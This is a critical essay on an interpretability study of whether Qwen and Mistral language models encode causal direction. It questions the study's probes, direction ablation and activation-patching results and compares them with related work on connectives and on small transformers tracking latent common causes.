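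Ding and Zhang subtracted the hidden state of each reversed prompt from that of its partner and found the line along which these differences were largest. They then removed this line from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B for 30 pairs of common-sense prompts. The model had given somewhat different next-word probabilities for the two prompts in a pair, and the removal shrank this difference by 96.3%. Removing a random line had almost no effect.

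The researchers conclude that the model uses this direction to compare the two prompts. But they chose the direction because the paired states differed along it, and they removed it just before the model produced its output. Removing it would probably make the outputs more alike whatever it represented, even if that were only a difference in wording.

The removal also pushed both states far outside their normal range, which may explain some of the fall in separation. On common-sense items, the component along the line averaged about 26, with a standard deviation of about 4, so setting it to zero moved a typical state by about seven standard deviations.

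Two of the comparison conditions count against the causal reading. In one, removing a line derived from nonsense prompts reduced the separation by only 31.7%. Prompts such as "zory affects gwet" have a causal direction too, although the researchers treat the nonsense line as an uninformative control. If the model represented direction independently of the topic, removing that line should have worked nearly as well. The other condition used LEACE, a method designed to erase everything a linear probe could use to predict a label. It reduced the separation by only 21.6%, which suggests that most of the difference between the outputs depended on information the probe could not read.

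### Swapping one number and copying a whole state

In the next experiment, the researchers changed the component along the line instead of removing it. According to the general description, they replaced it with the value from the paired prompt. If the component represented causal direction, this should have turned a forward question into a reverse one. According to the detailed results, however, they set the component for every anti-common-sense item to the average for common-sense items, or somewhat beyond it.

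Accuracy stayed between 49% and 51%. Ding and Zhang call this a failure to detect an effect, not proof that there is none. With 80 items, the margin of error was about 11 points either way. There was little reason to expect an improvement anyway, because the wrong answers included both yeses and noes, and pushing every state the same way would probably not correct both.

Copying a whole state seemed to work better. For 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly, the researchers replaced the last token's state with the state from a common-sense item that it had answered correctly. This procedure, called activation patching, corrected 24 of the 42 answers, or 57%. States from randomly chosen items corrected 31%, and adding the average difference between the two groups corrected 19%.

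However, they copied the state after the last layer. Only the output head comes after that point, so the patched model gives exactly the answer it would have given to the donor's question, whatever the original question was. The 57% therefore measures how often the donor's right answer happened to match the right answer to the original question. It is not evidence that the model held the correct direction for the items it got wrong.

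### Direct links, common causes and mere correlation

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the direction label in the main experiment is partly confounded with the format of the question. They rest their claim instead on a set of controlled items, which they call hard negatives. There are six types, with 24 items of each:

- a direct link from a to b, expressed as an equation without causal words;
- a common cause of a and b;
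- a correlation between a and b with no link;
- the words "a causes b" alongside evidence that contradicts them;
- two types with the same observed probabilities, one with a direct link and one with a common cause, which differ only in what the prompt says about interventions.

The right answer is yes for the two types with a direct link and no for the other four. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's answers were both right on every item, so there is no gap between them, although the researchers write that the gap survives this stricter test.

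The result shows that the model could distinguish a direct link from a common cause, and express the distinction in its answer, when the prompt supplied the evidence. An earlier probe had classified all 20 common-cause items and 11 of 20 correlation-only items as causal. The researchers attribute these errors to ambiguous wording. However, none of the six item types contains a reversed link or a chain, so the items don't test causal direction or intermediate variables.

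In harder versions, the probe was sometimes right where the model's answer was wrong, and sometimes the reverse. With a terser prompt, Mistral answered yes to every correlation-only item although the probe rejected them all, which is the kind of failure the paper's title describes. But when the researchers left both types with matched probabilities out of the probe's training data, the probe got only 2 of the 24 direct links right, while the model answered all 24 correctly. Neither a failed probe nor a wrong answer proves that the model lacks the information.

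### Other answer formats

The researchers also asked about the anti-common-sense links in several ways. The right answer was always that c causes e.

| Question | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Is c a "real" cause of e? | 11% | 24% |
| Did c cause e? | 26% | 69% |
| Direction written with an arrow | 71% | 98% |
| Choose A (c → e) or B (e → c) | 99% | 100% |

They conclude that the models have learned the direction and that the ordinary yes-or-no format hides this. The format clearly matters, but possibly for other reasons. The choice between A and B presupposes a link, so a model can pick the arrow stated in the premise even if it treats an effect of ear shape on tar deposits as unlikely. "No" is also a reasonable answer to whether ear shape is a "real" cause of anything in the lungs.

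The test also lacks questions whose right answer is "no" or "B", so a model that always said yes or always chose the first option would score 100%. A general preference for A can't fully explain the results, because Qwen2.5-7B chose A only about 38% of the time when A read "Yes, c causes e" and B read "No, c does not cause e". The model might still prefer A when both options are arrows, and swapping their order would show whether it does.

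When the researchers showed Qwen2.5-7B worked examples with written reasoning, it answered the "real cause" question correctly 79% of the time, up from 11%. They note that the examples taught it a general rule for such questions. The same limitation applies here, because every right answer was yes and the model may simply have learned to say yes more often.

The 72-billion-parameter model probably can express the direction in its output, at least sometimes. It answered correctly 96% of the time when the question asked about a "direct effect", the phrase CLadder uses in its premises.

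### Direction or wording

The probe may simply have read whether the question named the two variables in the same order as the premise. The cause usually comes first in CLadder's premises, so comparing the order would usually give the right direction even if the model had no grasp of what a cause is. This comparison is still more than copying, because the model has to relate two parts of the prompt.

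Changing the wording tests this explanation. The researchers wrote five versions of the questions, including a short one, a passive one and one in Chinese. A probe fitted to any one version was at least 96% accurate on that version. When they applied it to the other versions without refitting, accuracy averaged 67% and was about 50% for several combinations. So the model's states seem to contain the direction in a form that depends heavily on the wording.

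The probe fitted to the original wording scored 84% on the passive version, better than word order alone would predict. A passive normally reverses the order of the two names, and if this one did, a probe that only compared their order should have scored below 50%. A probe fitted to the passive version scored exactly 50% on the original wording.

The researchers also applied the CLadder probe for Qwen2.5-7B to CounterBench, a separate benchmark with invented names. At layer 24, the probe was 84% accurate on adjacent variables and 91% accurate on pairs linked through other variables. This is the best evidence that the model represents a stated direction separately from the topic, but the researchers picked layer 24 after seeing these results. At layer 8, which they used for this model in the main comparison, the probe was 65% and 70% accurate on the same two kinds of pairs, compared with 98%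 on CLadder's common-sense items. Much of what the probe detected at layer 8 must therefore have been specific to CLadder.

### Information that a model holds and uses

Even a probe that worked for every wording would not show that the model understands causes. Ding and Zhang say the same, and use "encode" to mean only that one can read the direction from the model's state. One can also read it from the prompt, so this does not require understanding. A more demanding test would reverse the direction inside the model and check whether several answers change together. If c → e became e → c, the model should stop predicting that setting c changes e and start predicting that setting e changes c.

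Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, come closer to showing that models use what they encode about a relation when they answer, though they tested the type of relation and not its direction. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", with "able" and "unable" as the options. Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the right answer. They then copied internal states from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time. Copying the state at "so" or "yet" changed the answer when they did it in the early and middle layers, while copying the state at the last token changed it from about layer 15 of 32 onward.

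The models therefore used the connective, and the information moved from that word to the end of the prompt before they answered. The researchers patched the word many layers before the output, so they were not just copying a finished answer. But "so" and "yet" distinguish an expected outcome from a surprising one. The studying comes first in both sentences, and the experiment does not test whether the models can tell which event is the cause.

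The clearest case of a network using a causal variable comes from *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 networks, each with only 4,051 parameters, to predict sequences of three symbols. Each symbol gave the value, plus or minus, of a parent variable or one of its two children, and the parent caused both children. The symbols came in random order, so their position did not reveal which variable was the cause.

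Suppose each child matches the parent 80% of the time. Given one child with the value plus, an ideal predictor should put the chance that the parent is plus at 80%, and the chance that the other child is plus at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If both children are plus, the chance for the parent rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

The networks came close to these predictions, and did fairly well even on one set of symbols for which they had never had to predict the parent after both children. Their internal states contained a line that tracked the evidence about the parent. When the researchers moved a state along this line, the predictions for the parent and the other child shifted together, in almost exactly the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. The networks therefore encoded an estimate of the common cause and used it in their predictions. Ding and Zhang's interventions do not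 show the same for causal direction.

Yet these networks cannot have learned from the sequences which way the arrows point. A chain running from one child through the parent to the other child would produce the same probabilities, since the two graphs are Markov equivalent. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that one cannot recover the parent's exact causal role in this setting. The networks learned which variable connects the other two, but they could not have learned from their training data whether it was a common cause or an intermediate variable.
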